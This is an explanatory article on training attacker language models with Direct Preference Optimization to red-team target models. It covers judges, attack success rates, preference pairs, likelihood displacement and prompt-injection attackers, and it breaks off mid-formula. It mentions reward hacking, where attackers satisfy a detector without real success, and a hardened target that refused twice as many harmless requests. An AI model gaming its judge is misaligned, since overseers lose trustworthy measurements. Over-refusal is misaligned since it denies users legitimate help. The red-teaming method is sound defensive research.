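# Training a Red-Teaming Model with Direct Preference Optimization on Its Own Earlier Attacks

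## What is an attacker model, and what happens in a round of training?

An attacker model is a language model trained to write prompts that make another language model, the target, misbehave. If the attacker finds a prompt that gets the target to write malware or give away private data, the target's developers can try to fix the fault before someone malicious finds it. An attacker can also learn from its own earlier attacks. In each round, it writes a batch of prompts, a classifier sorts them into successes and failures, and a training method called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the successful prompts relative to the failed ones. The updated attacker then writes the next batch.

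### Red teaming, by hand and by machine

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. According to *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the name comes from American war games in which a "blue team" fought an enemy "red team", and it reached AI through cybersecurity. Attacks on language models are mostly text. A tester knows what the model is not supposed to do and tries one prompt after another until the model does it.

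At first people wrote these prompts. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 crowdworkers tried to get harmful responses from Anthropic's AI models. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and the group produced 38,961 attacks. About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 people, so even a large human red team may draw on fairly few ideas. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) argues for automation partly by noting that Meta's red teaming of Llama 2-Chat took more than 350 people and several months.

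Cost is one reason to automate red-teaming, and volume is another. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which announced an attacker model of the same name, says that human exercises yield good examples, but far fewer and less varied ones than developers need to train a model to resist attack. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which means planting instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. On one set of test scenarios, it found a working attack in 84% of cases, against 13% for human red-teamers. The technical paper on the model, also titled *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), cautions that people may still find kinds of attack that the model would not try.

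CSET points out that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, and automating it does not remove this limit.

### Who decides that an attack worked

Each attack has a goal, such as getting the target to help build a phishing website. The attacker writes a prompt for that goal, the target responds, and a judge decides whether the response counts as a failure. The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a small classifier or another large language model. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found classifiers in 39, language-model judges in 35, phrase matching in 14 and human annotation in 13, often in combination.

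These judges disagree. In one of Wan and colleagues' tests, Meta's Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier also from Meta, flagged the story for violence, while the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark let it pass as parody. Such disagreement is a more serious problem when training an attacker than when comparing two models, because the attacker learns to produce whatever the judge counts as a success. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes early runs that rewarded the attacker directly with an automatic detector's verdict on a single goal. These runs typically produced simpler attacks and more reward hacking, meaning prompts that satisfy the detector without achieving what the detector is meant to measure.

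Researchers usually summarise the judge's verdicts as an attack success rate (ASR), a term with two meanings. In *HarmBench* (2024), it is the percentage of attacks that elicit the behaviour. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the published figure is more often the percentage of goals for which at least one attempt succeeds, and that researchers differ in how many attempts they allow per goal. A best-of-k score credits the attacker with the best of k attempts at each goal. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), for example, scores its attacker on the best of ten.

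Suppose an attacker writes ten prompts for each of 100 goals, and 50 of the 1,000 prompts succeed. The best-of-10 score is 50% if the successes fall on 50 different goals, but only 5% if they all fall on five goals. Either way, the ASR per attack is 5%.

Allowing more attempts also raises the score, even if the attacks are no better. If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that when p is 1%, the chance over 90 attempts is about 60%. They add that the formula may not hold for an attacker that adapts between attempts. Even so, the effect is a good reason to check k before interpreting any ASR.

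### One round, step by step

A round is one cycle of writing attacks, scoring them and updating the attacker. A turn is one exchange of messages between attacker and target, and a single attack may take several turns (most of the crowdworkers' conversations had one to four). The literature does not use these terms consistently. For example, *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a "three round" attack that has three turns in the sense used here.

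The attacker needs some skill at writing attacks before the first round. Removing a model's safety training is not enough, since models without guardrails in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) were willing to attack but did it poorly. Researchers therefore tend to train the attacker on example attacks first. In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B on about 16,000 entries from a collection of adversarial prompts, many of them written or rewritten by people.

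A round starts with a choice of goals for the attacker. Diao and colleagues use 5,000 seed prompts, each containing three example attacks of one type to show the attacker what to write. The attacker then writes several attacks per seed, five in this case. It picks each word at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the same seed gives five different attacks. Each attack goes to the target five times because the target's answers also vary. The judge, here Llama Guard 2, then marks the resulting 5,000 × 5 × 5 = 125,000 responses as safe or unsafe.

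Diao and colleagues use those verdicts to build the training data. They pair attacks that drew an unsafe response with attacks that did not, which gives about 4,800 pairs per round, slightly less than one per seed prompt. They update the attacker on these pairs and start the next round with the updated attacker, for three rounds in total.

Other designs keep the order of choosing goals, attacking, judging and updating, but change the details. Ge and colleagues use the successful prompts from one round as seeds for the next, whereas Diao and colleagues return to the same collection every round. Some designs also retrain the target within the round.

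### Three ways to update the attacker

In supervised fine-tuning, researchers keep the attacks that worked, discard the rest, and train the attacker to imitate the ones they kept by assigning them a higher probability. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) first had the attacker write half a million questions from a one-line instruction, before any fine-tuning. Their target was a 280-billion-parameter chatbot from DeepMind, which gave offensive replies to 18,444 of the questions (3.7%). They fine-tuned the attacker on 90% of those questions, in a single pass to avoid narrowing its output too much. The attacker then succeeded more often, but its questions were less varied. The weakness of this method is that the attacker learns nothing from failed questions, which numbered more than 480,000 here.

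In reinforcement learning, the attacker writes a prompt, the target responds, the judge returns a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring prompts more likely. In the online form, the attacker keeps writing new prompts as it trains, so it always learns from its current behaviour. Perez and colleagues used an algorithm that compares each score with a predicted score. They also added a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the attacker's word probabilities have drifted from where they started, because without it the attacker could settle on a single high-scoring prompt. With the lightest penalty they tried, the attacker drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Researchers now call this repetition of one successful idea mode collapse.

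Preference optimisation takes two attacks on the same goal, marks one as the winner and the other as the loser, and trains the attacker to favour the winner. Unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the attacker can learn from failed attacks. The judge only has to rank the two attacks, not give each a reliable score. DPO is the best-known version. It needs no separate reward model, and its loss keeps the attacker close to a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model. The beta setting controls how strongly. Researchers can also collect a whole batch of attacks before training on any of them, which is why DPO work divides naturally into rounds. Each pair needs a winner and a loser, so if the judge only gives yes-or-no verdicts, a goal on which every attack fails or every attack succeeds yields no pairs.

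These methods arrived roughly in that order. In 2022 Perez and colleagues trained attackers by imitation and by reinforcement learning against a fixed chatbot. In 2023 Ge and colleagues at Meta repeated the cycle over four rounds, updating the attacker by imitation and retraining the target along the way. Preference-trained attackers followed in 2024. Hardy and colleagues used Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO, because they wanted prompts that were natural as well as effective and judged that DPO did not support a reward with several parts. Diao and colleagues used DPO to train both the attacker and the target. Reinforcement learning also remained in use, including for GPT-Red, whose training used an amount of compute that Wallace and colleagues put on the scale of OpenAI's largest post-training reinforcement learning runs.

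### Measuring a model and hardening it

Sources differ on what red teaming is for. CSET holds that "red-teaming does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it". Ganguli and colleagues include repair in their definition, in which one probes a model for harmful outputs and then updates the model to avoid them. Both uses are legitimate, but they require different things of an attacker, and its success rate means something different in each.

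When the purpose is measurement, the target stays fixed. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) run DPO repeatedly against the same target, which is Llama-3.1 8B in most of their experiments. If the goals, the judge and k also stay the same, a higher ASR in a later round means that the attacker has become better at beating this target under this judge. A narrow attacker can still be useful, because one reliable trick is enough to expose a weakness, but it will reveal little about the target's other weaknesses.

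When the goal is to harden the target model, the attacks become training data for it. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes a cycle in which one model generates attacks, developers fine-tune a model to withstand them, and the process repeats. If the attacker has only one trick, the target learns to resist that trick and little else. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues list diversity among their requirements for GPT-Red, which OpenAI used to train its GPT-5.6 model.

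The attack success rate (ASR) is also harder to interpret when the target changes. Before any DPO, Diao and colleagues' attacker had an ASR of 54.89% against the original target, and the same attacker had an ASR of 3.12% against the target after three rounds of hardening. When both models are being trained, the attacker can improve a good deal while its ASR falls, and a steady ASR may only mean that the two are improving at the same pace.

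The attacker makes its own training data from prompts it can already write, and an imperfect judge sorts them. The method is appealing for either purpose because it seems able to continue indefinitely, with each round producing a better attacker to make the next round's data, but a few more rounds may just as well lead the attacker to its own version of "invisible". Does each further round make the attacker stronger, and for how long?

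## How does DPO turn winning and losing prompts into a stronger attacker?

DPO raises the winning attack's probability only relative to the losing one's, so the loss can fall even as the model becomes less likely to produce either attack. The derivation of the loss explains why.

### From reward to loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method for chatbots, which receive a prompt and learn to write better responses. An attacker receives a goal and learns to write better prompts, so the same derivation works with different inputs and outputs. The symbols are:

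- g is a goal, and a is an attack written for it.
- π(a | g) is the probability that the attacker, given g, writes exactly a.
- π_ref(a | g) is the same probability under the reference model.
- r(g, a) is the reward, a number that is higher the better the attack works. The target's response enters the derivation only through this number.
- β is beta, a positive number that sets the price of moving away from the reference model.

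The derivation starts from ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty. For each goal, the ideal attacker maximises

average of r(g, a) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average is over attacks that the attacker writes, and the KL divergence is the average of log[π(a | g) / π_ref(a | g)] over the same attacks. All logarithms here are natural ones.

The penalty keeps the attacker near the reference model, and so within the space of readable text, because nobody can search the much larger space of all possible word sequences. This reason is less obvious than the one for a chatbot, whose output users have to read. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* acknowledges that an attacker that explored more widely would arguably make the target more robust.

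This problem has an exact solution:

π*(a | g) = π_ref(a | g) · exp(r(g, a) / β) / Z(g)

Z(g) is the normalising constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it equals the sum of π_ref(a | g) · exp(r(g, a) / β) over all possible attacks. We can check the solution by rewriting the objective in terms of π*, which gives β · log Z(g) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

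The ideal attacker is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If a successful attack gets a reward of 1 and a failed one gets 0, then with β at 1, the probability of each successful attack rises by a factor of about 2.7 relative to each failed one. With β at 0.1, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000. Even then, an attack that the reference model would write once in a trillion attempts will still be rare.

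Z(g) is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the problem by solving the equation for the reward instead:

r(g, a) = β · log[π*(a | g) / π_ref(a | g)] + β · log Z(g)

They then need a link between rewards and preferences, for which they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a winner w beats a loser l as

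P(w beats l) = exp(r(g, w)) / [exp(r(g, w)) + exp(r(g, l))] = σ(r(g, w) − r(g, l))

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Since β · log Z(g) depends on the goal and not on the attack, it is the same for w and l, and it cancels. It would not cancel if the two attacks had different goals, which is why both attacks in a pair must share one.

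The last step is to put the attacker in training, π, in place of the ideal one and to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is then

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(w | g) / π_ref(w | g)) − log(π(l | g) / π_ref(l | g))])

and training lowers its average over all pairs. The quantity inside σ is the margin. Computing it takes four log-probabilities, two from the attacker and two from the reference model. Li and colleagues train their attacker with this loss. Their reward is the log-probability that the target gives to a chosen string, but DPO only uses it to decide which of two attacks is the winner, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.

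Under the Bradley-Terry model, preferences are noisy, so the weaker attack sometimes wins. A judge that always gives the same verdict on a pair doesn't fit this well, because a win probability of exactly 1 requires an infinite difference in reward. On such a pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. In the derivation, β controls how far the attacker moves from the reference model, but in practice the learning rate and the number of training steps also limit this movement.

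### What one update changes

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β · σ(−margin) · [∇ log π(w | g) − ∇ log π(l | g)]

where ∇ marks the direction in the attacker's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. Training steps against the gradient, so each step pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down.

The factor σ(−margin) is the pair's weight. It is 0.5 when the attacker is identical to the reference model, and with a wide margin it approaches 1 if the attacker ranks the pair wrongly and 0 if it ranks the pair correctly. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the attacker still gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model without the weight, its output could degenerate, and one summary of a forum post turned into the word "when" repeated over and over.

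"Ranking" here means ranking relative to the reference model. The table gives the loss for four possible states of the attacker, using a pair whose reference log-probabilities are −40 for the winner and −38 for the loser, with β at 0.1.

| State of the attacker | Winner | Loser | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Winner up, loser down | −37 | −43 | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.31 |
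| Both down | −42 | −50 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Moved the wrong way | −42 | −35 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.62 |

Before training, the attacker is about seven times as likely to write the loser as the winner (e^2 is 7.4). Even so, the loss is log 2, or 0.693, as it is for every pair at the start, because the attacker is still identical to the reference model. In the second row, the winner's log-probability has risen by 3 and the loser's has fallen by 5, so the margin is 0.1 × (3 + 5) = 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.371. The attacker is now about 20 times as likely to write the winning attack as it was before training, which is the desired result.

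The third row has a lower DPO loss, even though the winning attack has become less likely. The winner's log-probability has fallen by 2 and the loser's by 12, so the margin is 0.1 × (−2 + 12) = 1.0. The attacker now writes the winning attack about a seventh as often as before training. The probability taken from both attacks has moved to other texts, and the judge may not have scored any of them.

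### When the winner becomes less likely

The third row shows what often happens in practice. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked 100 preference pairs while training GPT-2 Medium, a small language model. Between the first and the thousandth pass over the data, the average log-probability of the winners fell from −247.2 to −308.3, while that of the losers fell from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap widened from 11.7 to 128.6, so the loss fell even though the winners had become less likely.

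Several papers had reported the effect before *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named it likelihood displacement. The paper defines it as a fall in the winners' average log-probability while the loss also falls. It can be benign if the probability moves to texts about as good as the winner, such as paraphrases. The paper calls it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse texts.

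Their simplest experiment used one prompt and one-word answers. They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 while that of "Yes" rose. In a more worrying experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. For over 70% of the requests, both answers in the pair were refusals, with one marked as better. DPO instead lowered the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

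Razin and colleagues trace the effect to similarity between winner and loser. A language model represents the text so far as a vector, called a hidden embedding, which it uses to predict the next word. If two texts produce similar embeddings, an update that lowers the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other too. Their similarity score is the inner product of the winner's summed embeddings and the loser's, minus the squared length of the winner's sum. When they trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the winners' probability fell more in higher-scoring groups and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other did not predict the effect.

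All of this concerns models that answer users, and attackers may be more exposed to the same problem. In refusal training, the refusal and the compliant answer look very different. But the judge scores an attack by the target's response, so a winning attack and a losing one can differ by only a few words. Training in rounds partly protects the attacker, because the updated attacker writes a new batch of prompts, and if its probability has moved to useless ones, the judge will mark them as failures.

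*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) gives one explanation for why the penalty in the original objective doesn't prevent this. It proves that the same DPO loss also follows from a second objective, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Suppose that some response outside the dataset deserves at least as high a reward as those inside it, which is likely when the dataset holds two responses per prompt. The best solution to the second objective then cuts every response in the dataset, including the winners, to at most 37% of its reference probability. So minimising the loss doesn't guarantee that the model stays near the reference everywhere.

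The probability of winning responses can also keep falling as training continues. When Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries for four passes over the same data, 99.63% of the winners that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in every later one. The summaries also got worse, with the trained model beating the original in 51.8% of comparisons after one pass but only 34.7% after four.

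*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured how DPO shifts probability among responses. In a 410-million-parameter model, DPO lowered the probability of winning responses by 11.9 log units, losing responses by 26.35 and unrelated responses by 27.55, while raising that of the model's single most likely output by 5.85. This is known as the squeezing effect. An attacker with the same problem would tend to repeat its most likely prompt, and Li and colleagues did find that some of their DPO runs settled mainly on one strategy, asking the target to repeat a given text.

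### Remedies for displacement

The simplest remedy is to add a term that rewards the model for assigning the winner a high probability. This negative log-likelihood (NLL) term is the loss used in supervised fine-tuning, so the model also learns to imitate the winners. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B-chat on school maths problems and found the term crucial. On the same pairs, the winners lost probability under plain DPO but gained it with the extra term, and accuracy rose from 61.8% to 73.1%.

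Later results are mixed:

- *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found that the term made results worse over several rounds and suspected it of narrowing the model's output.
- Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, saw no benefit on maths, which they explain by the fact that their winners weren't losing much probability in the first place.
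- *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that a similar term largely stopped the winners' decline, but the model still lost ability on tasks outside its training.
- In *ECHO* (2026), which studies a collapse in the model's vocabulary during preference training, the term did not prevent the collapse.

I expect the term to help if the winning prompts are becoming less probable under the attacker, and to do little otherwise, so it makes sense to track their log-probabilities before adding it.

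Other remedies change how the loss treats the loser. Mouiche and Bahi compared several on the same small model:

| Method | Change in winners | Change in unrelated responses | Change in gap between winner and loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | 14.45 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.07 | 14.81 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −7.82 | 8.48 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −3.02 | 7.77 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.17 | −1.42 | 8.48 |

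*DPO-Shift* (2025) reduces the weight on the loser for all pairs alike. Hardy and colleagues chose IPO, a relative of DPO, for their attacker. Cal-DPO ties the implied rewards to fixed values. Mouiche and Bahi's Gate-DPO weakens the push on a loser only once that loser is already very unlikely. The methods that protect the winners also produce a smaller gap between winners and losers, so a large gap is not a reliable sign of good training.

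A third approach is to filter the pairs. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs whose winner and loser were least similar, and this raised refusal rates more than adding an imitation term did. An attacker's developers could filter the same way, but they would have to discard most of the attacks they had run.

### Offline, iterative and online DPO

The DPO loss doesn't depend on who wrote the attacks or when, so developers can choose how often to replace the training data. There are three common arrangements.

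Offline DPO uses one fixed dataset of pairs collected before training. As the attacker changes, it may stop writing prompts like those in the dataset. Iterative DPO trains in rounds, with a new batch of pairs for each round. In online DPO, the attacker writes new attacks before every update. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* describes an online DPO loss for training the attacker and target together.

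Lanchantin and colleagues treat these as points on one scale, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the data. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at several points on this scale, fresh data helped a lot, but refreshing at every update added little over refreshing less often. On a set of maths problems, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline DPO, 58.9% with a refresh every 100 updates, and 58.7% with a refresh at every update. On general instructions, the win rate against a reference chatbot was 53.2% offline, 81.6% with a refresh every ten updates, and 83.1% fully online.

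That is encouraging for attackers trained in rounds, because each refresh requires sending new attacks to the target and judging the responses. But Lanchantin and colleagues found that training on general instructions was too unstable when they refreshed only every 100 updates. A round of attacker training can last much longer than that, so their results don't show that three or four long rounds would match online training.

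*Humanline* (2025) summarises earlier comparisons as showing that online DPO closes much, but not all, of the gap to PPO, a standard online reinforcement learning algorithm. It also notes that online training generally takes more compute and is less stable than offline training.

### Resetting the reference model

Unlike offline DPO, training in rounds requires developers to choose a reference model for round two. They can keep the original attacker or reset the reference to the latest attacker. Li and colleagues reset it every round.

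If the reference model stays fixed and the reward doesn't change, the ideal attacker is the same in every round. Later rounds supply better examples for reaching it, but β limits how far the attacker can move from the original model in total. If the reference is reset to the latest attacker before each round, β limits only how far the attacker moves within that round. If each round reached its exact optimum under the same reward, it would apply the factor exp(r / β) again, so three rounds at a β of 0.1 would produce the same attacker as one round at a β of 0.033.

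Suppose that round one leaves the attacker at −37 for the winner and −43 for the loser in the worked pair, and the same pair comes up again in round two. Under the original reference, its loss starts at 0.371 and its weight at 0.31, because the attacker has already learned most of what it can from the pair. Resetting the reference returns the margin to zero, the loss to 0.693 and the weight to 0.50. Training then pushes the two attacks further apart as if the pair were new.

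Resetting the reference therefore helps the model keep improving but restrains it less. But a fixed reference is not always safer. In Lanchantin and colleagues' maths experiments, online DPO with a fixed reference made the model's answers collapse in length, and its reward on held-out problems also fell.

A compromise is to build the reference from several earlier models. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) scored models by their win rate against GPT-4.1-nano, corrected for answer length. Ordinary iterative DPO peaked at 28.7 in round two and fell to 23.4 in round three. With a simple average of past models as the reference, the score reached 31.6 in round three, and with a learned weighting it reached 38.8.

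Starting each round from the previous model can also amplify whatever the pairs happen to favour. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested whether repeated training strengthens personality traits. When DPO continued from the previous cycle's model, two of the traits grew stronger over successive cycles, in some runs to an extreme, and coherence sometimes deteriorated badly. When DPO did not continue from the previous model, the traits grew stronger in only one configuration, and stopped growing after the second cycle.

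### How many rounds helped in ordinary tasks

Iterative DPO became popular for chatbots and maths before most of the work on attackers was done. Pang and colleagues had their model write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school maths problems, paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, trained the model on the pairs and repeated the process. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over four rounds. They suggest that reusing the same problems sets an upper limit on accuracy, which could also apply to an attacker that returns to the same goals.

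Two rounds reached 78.0%, compared with 74.8% for one round with twice as many pairs, so the gains did not come simply from having more data. The second round helped because the improved model wrote the solutions used in that round.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on a reward model's scores and found that by round three its answers had grown to almost three times the length of GPT-4's, with a lot of meaningless repetition. After they added a penalty on length, the chatbot's answers stayed about as long as GPT-4's, and its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Preview rose from 17.7% to 29.4%, 42.1% and 50.5% over three rounds. However, its maths score fell from 72.0% to 65.8% on the benchmark that Pang and colleagues used. An attacker learns from a judge's verdicts instead of a reward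 model's scores, and any quirk in those verdicts could grow from round to round in the same way.

More recent work also finds most of the benefit in the first few rounds. *ImProver 2* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite mathematical proofs, reports that results peaked in round two or three, depending on the measure, then plateaued or declined. It attributes this to the model having already learned the most common and useful rewrites. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) ran up to six rounds on a model that describes another model's internal activations in words. Gains were large in the first few rounds and small in later ones, while the descriptions became more repetitive. The paper therefore took its final model from whichever round scored best on validation data.

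The closest parallel to training an attacker is *Supplement Generation Training for Enhancing Agentic Task Performance* (Cho, Bonadiman and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write short hints for a larger model that the researchers could not retrain. A hint counted as a winner if the larger model then solved its task and as a loser if it didn't. From the second round on, the small model wrote 20 hints per task, and Cho and colleagues trained it on the resulting pairs with DPO plus an NLL term. The larger model performed 21% better with the hints than without them, so a small model can evidently learn what to write for a larger one from only the larger one's successes and failures. The procedure for training an attacker is the same, except that a prompt wins if the larger model breaks its rules.

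## How are the winning and losing prompts chosen?

DPO learns only from the difference between the two prompts in a pair, so the attacker learns whatever tends to separate winners from losers. If successful prompts happen to be longer, for example, it will learn to write longer prompts, whether or not length helped them succeed. The winner in each pair therefore needs to have won because it was the better attack.

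### Same goal, same context

The DPO derivation only works if both prompts in a pair share a goal. This also matters in practice because some goals are much easier than others. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, trained an attacker to hijack AI agents in simulated workplaces. It succeeded 77.1% of the time in the Slack environment but only 16.9% in the Workspace environment.

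Suppose we paired random Slack attacks with random Workspace attacks and kept the pairs in which exactly one succeeded. At those rates, the Slack attack would win in about 94% of them. Training on these pairs would mostly raise the probability of whatever the attacker already writes for Slack, good or bad, and lower the probability of whatever it writes for Workspace. The attacker would learn which goals are easy but very little about how to attack. If it chooses its own topics, it could also stop attempting the hard ones.

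The context has to match too. In a conversation, both attacks should follow the same earlier messages, or one may win only because the conversation had a better opening. Zhu and Yang are stricter, and only compare attacks that share a user task, a malicious goal and a strategy, such as presenting the planted text as an update to the user's request. Because both attacks in a pair use the same strategy, the attacker gets better at carrying out each of the six strategies but doesn't learn which one to choose.

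### What counts as a better attack

With a yes-or-no judge, two attacks form a pair only if one succeeds and the other fails. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts at a goal have a 65% chance of including at least one success. If each has a 1% chance, that falls to 9.6%. The hardest goals therefore produce the fewest pairs, even though the attacker has the most to learn on them.

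Luck also affects the verdicts, since the target's responses vary. Suppose one attack works 60% of the time and another 40%. If we try each once and keep the pair only when the results differ, the weaker attack wins in 31% of the kept pairs. DPO can tolerate this noise. In fact, pairs made this way fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the reward equal to log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the attack's chance of success. Diao and colleagues try each attack five times, which gives a better estimate of p but needs five times as many responses from the target.

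Researchers can get a finer score from the target's probabilities. They choose an unwanted response in advance and measure the probability the target assigns to it after each attack. This lets them rank two attacks that both fail, without using a judge or generating any responses. But they need access to these probabilities, which many commercial services don't offer. The score also depends on the exact wording of the chosen response, so an attack that draws out the same harmful content in different words may score badly.

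A third option is to score how a whole conversation or agent task ends. This is closest to what developers care about, but a single score for many steps doesn't show which step went wrong. Some researchers give partial credit for this reason. Others have a judge compare two attacks directly instead of scoring each one, as in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*.

### Scoring with the target's probabilities

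Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, train an attacker and a target together. They start from a public dataset of 42,537 conversations, each with a preferred and a dispreferred final response. The attacker rewrites the user's last message eight times to make it more harmful. Each rewrite a then gets the score

log[π_T(bad | a) / π_T(good | a)] − α · log[π_0(bad | a) / π_0(good | a)]

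where π_T is the current target, π_0 is the original model, and "good" and "bad" are the preferred and dispreferred responses. The part before the minus sign measures how strongly the target now leans towards the bad response. The part after it is a baseline, which takes away some of the credit for weaknesses that the original model already had. The setting α controls how much.

The highest-scoring rewrite becomes the winner and the lowest-scoring one becomes the loser. DPO updates the attacker on that pair. A separate DPO update trains the target to prefer the good response when it receives the winning rewrite. The process runs for 30 iterations, each with 1,024 conversations and new rewrites.

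The score has two weaknesses. First, the target starts as the original model, so with α at 1 the two parts cancel and every rewrite scores zero. Second, because the score is a ratio, it can rise while the harmful response becomes less likely. If a rewrite lowers the log-probability of the harmful response from −60 to −62 and that of the good response from −50 to −58, the first part of the score rises from −10 to −4. A rewrite that merely changes the subject could have this effect.

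To find out what the attacker's training contributed, Wang and colleagues also ran a version in which the attacker never changed, and another in which a separately trained reward model replaced their score. The table gives success rates for four standard HarmBench attacks against the resulting targets, all based on Mistral-7B. A lower rate is better for the target.

| How the target was trained | Direct request | Rewritten request | Rewritten, with examples | Optimised suffix |
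|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.25% | 46.25% | 43.75% | 67.50% |
| Ordinary DPO, no attacker | 32.50% | 33.00% | 33.75% | 58.75% |
| Fixed attacker | 31.25% | 30.50% | 37.50% | 55.00% |
| Trained attacker, reward model | 22.50% | 23.25% | 22.50% | 48.75% |
| Trained attacker, target's probabilities | 11.25% | 16.00% | 23.75% | 41.25% |

The fixed attacker was barely better than no attacker, so most of the benefit came from updating it. Scoring with the target's probabilities beat scoring with the reward model on three of the four attacks. This second comparison is less reliable, because Wang and colleagues tried several values of the attacker's beta with the probability-based score but list only one for the reward model.

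The paper's examples suggest why the versions differ. The fixed attacker mostly restated the original request, and the one trained on the reward model kept claiming to be writing a thriller. The attacker trained on the target's probabilities used irony and presupposition. These are only a few examples, though, and they don't measure variety.

Other results are weaker. On Llama-3-8B, which was already hard to attack, training the attacker made no difference to direct requests or optimised suffixes. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the Mistral targets' responses with the original model's on 60 prompts. The target trained with the full method won 83.33% of these comparisons and the one trained with a fixed attacker won 80.00%, a difference of two prompts. The win rate was 83.33% with α at 0.2 but 71.67% at both 0.1 and 0.4, which looks more like noise than a real optimum.

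The full method also made the Mistral target refuse 40.89% of a set of harmless requests, up from 20.00%. All of these numbers describe the target. A more robust target suggests the attacker found useful weaknesses, but the numbers don't measure how much stronger the attacker became.

### Rewarding prompts that sound natural

An attacker trained only to succeed may write prompts that no user would ever type. Hardy and colleagues designed ASTPrompter to find failures that could arise in ordinary use. The attacker continues a harmless Reddit conversation, the target continues it further, and a classifier called Detoxify scores the text for toxicity from 0 to 1. The reward is a weighted sum of three parts:

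- the toxicity of the target's text
- the toxicity of the attack and the target's text taken together
- the average log-probability, per token, that the target assigns to the attack, which favours text that the target could have written itself.

The last part also breaks ties. If neither of two attacks leads to anything toxic, the more natural one wins, so the attacker learns to stay fluent even when it fails.

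To build pairs, the attacker writes two alternative attacks that continue the same conversation. The target responds to each, and the reward determines the winner. Both conversations then continue, each with two new attacks, so three turns give 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 pairs. The reward covers only the current turn, so an attack that sets up a later failure gets no credit for it.

Toxic responses were too rare at first for the attacker, ASTPrompter, to learn quickly from its own attempts, so Hardy and colleagues replaced about half of the pairs with ones based on texts already known to elicit toxicity. They cut each text at a random point and had the attacker continue the first part. The real ending counted as the winner and the attacker's continuation as the loser, without any scoring.

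### How Identity Preference Optimization works

Hardy and colleagues train the attacker with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). For one pair, its loss is

loss = (h − 1 / (2β))²

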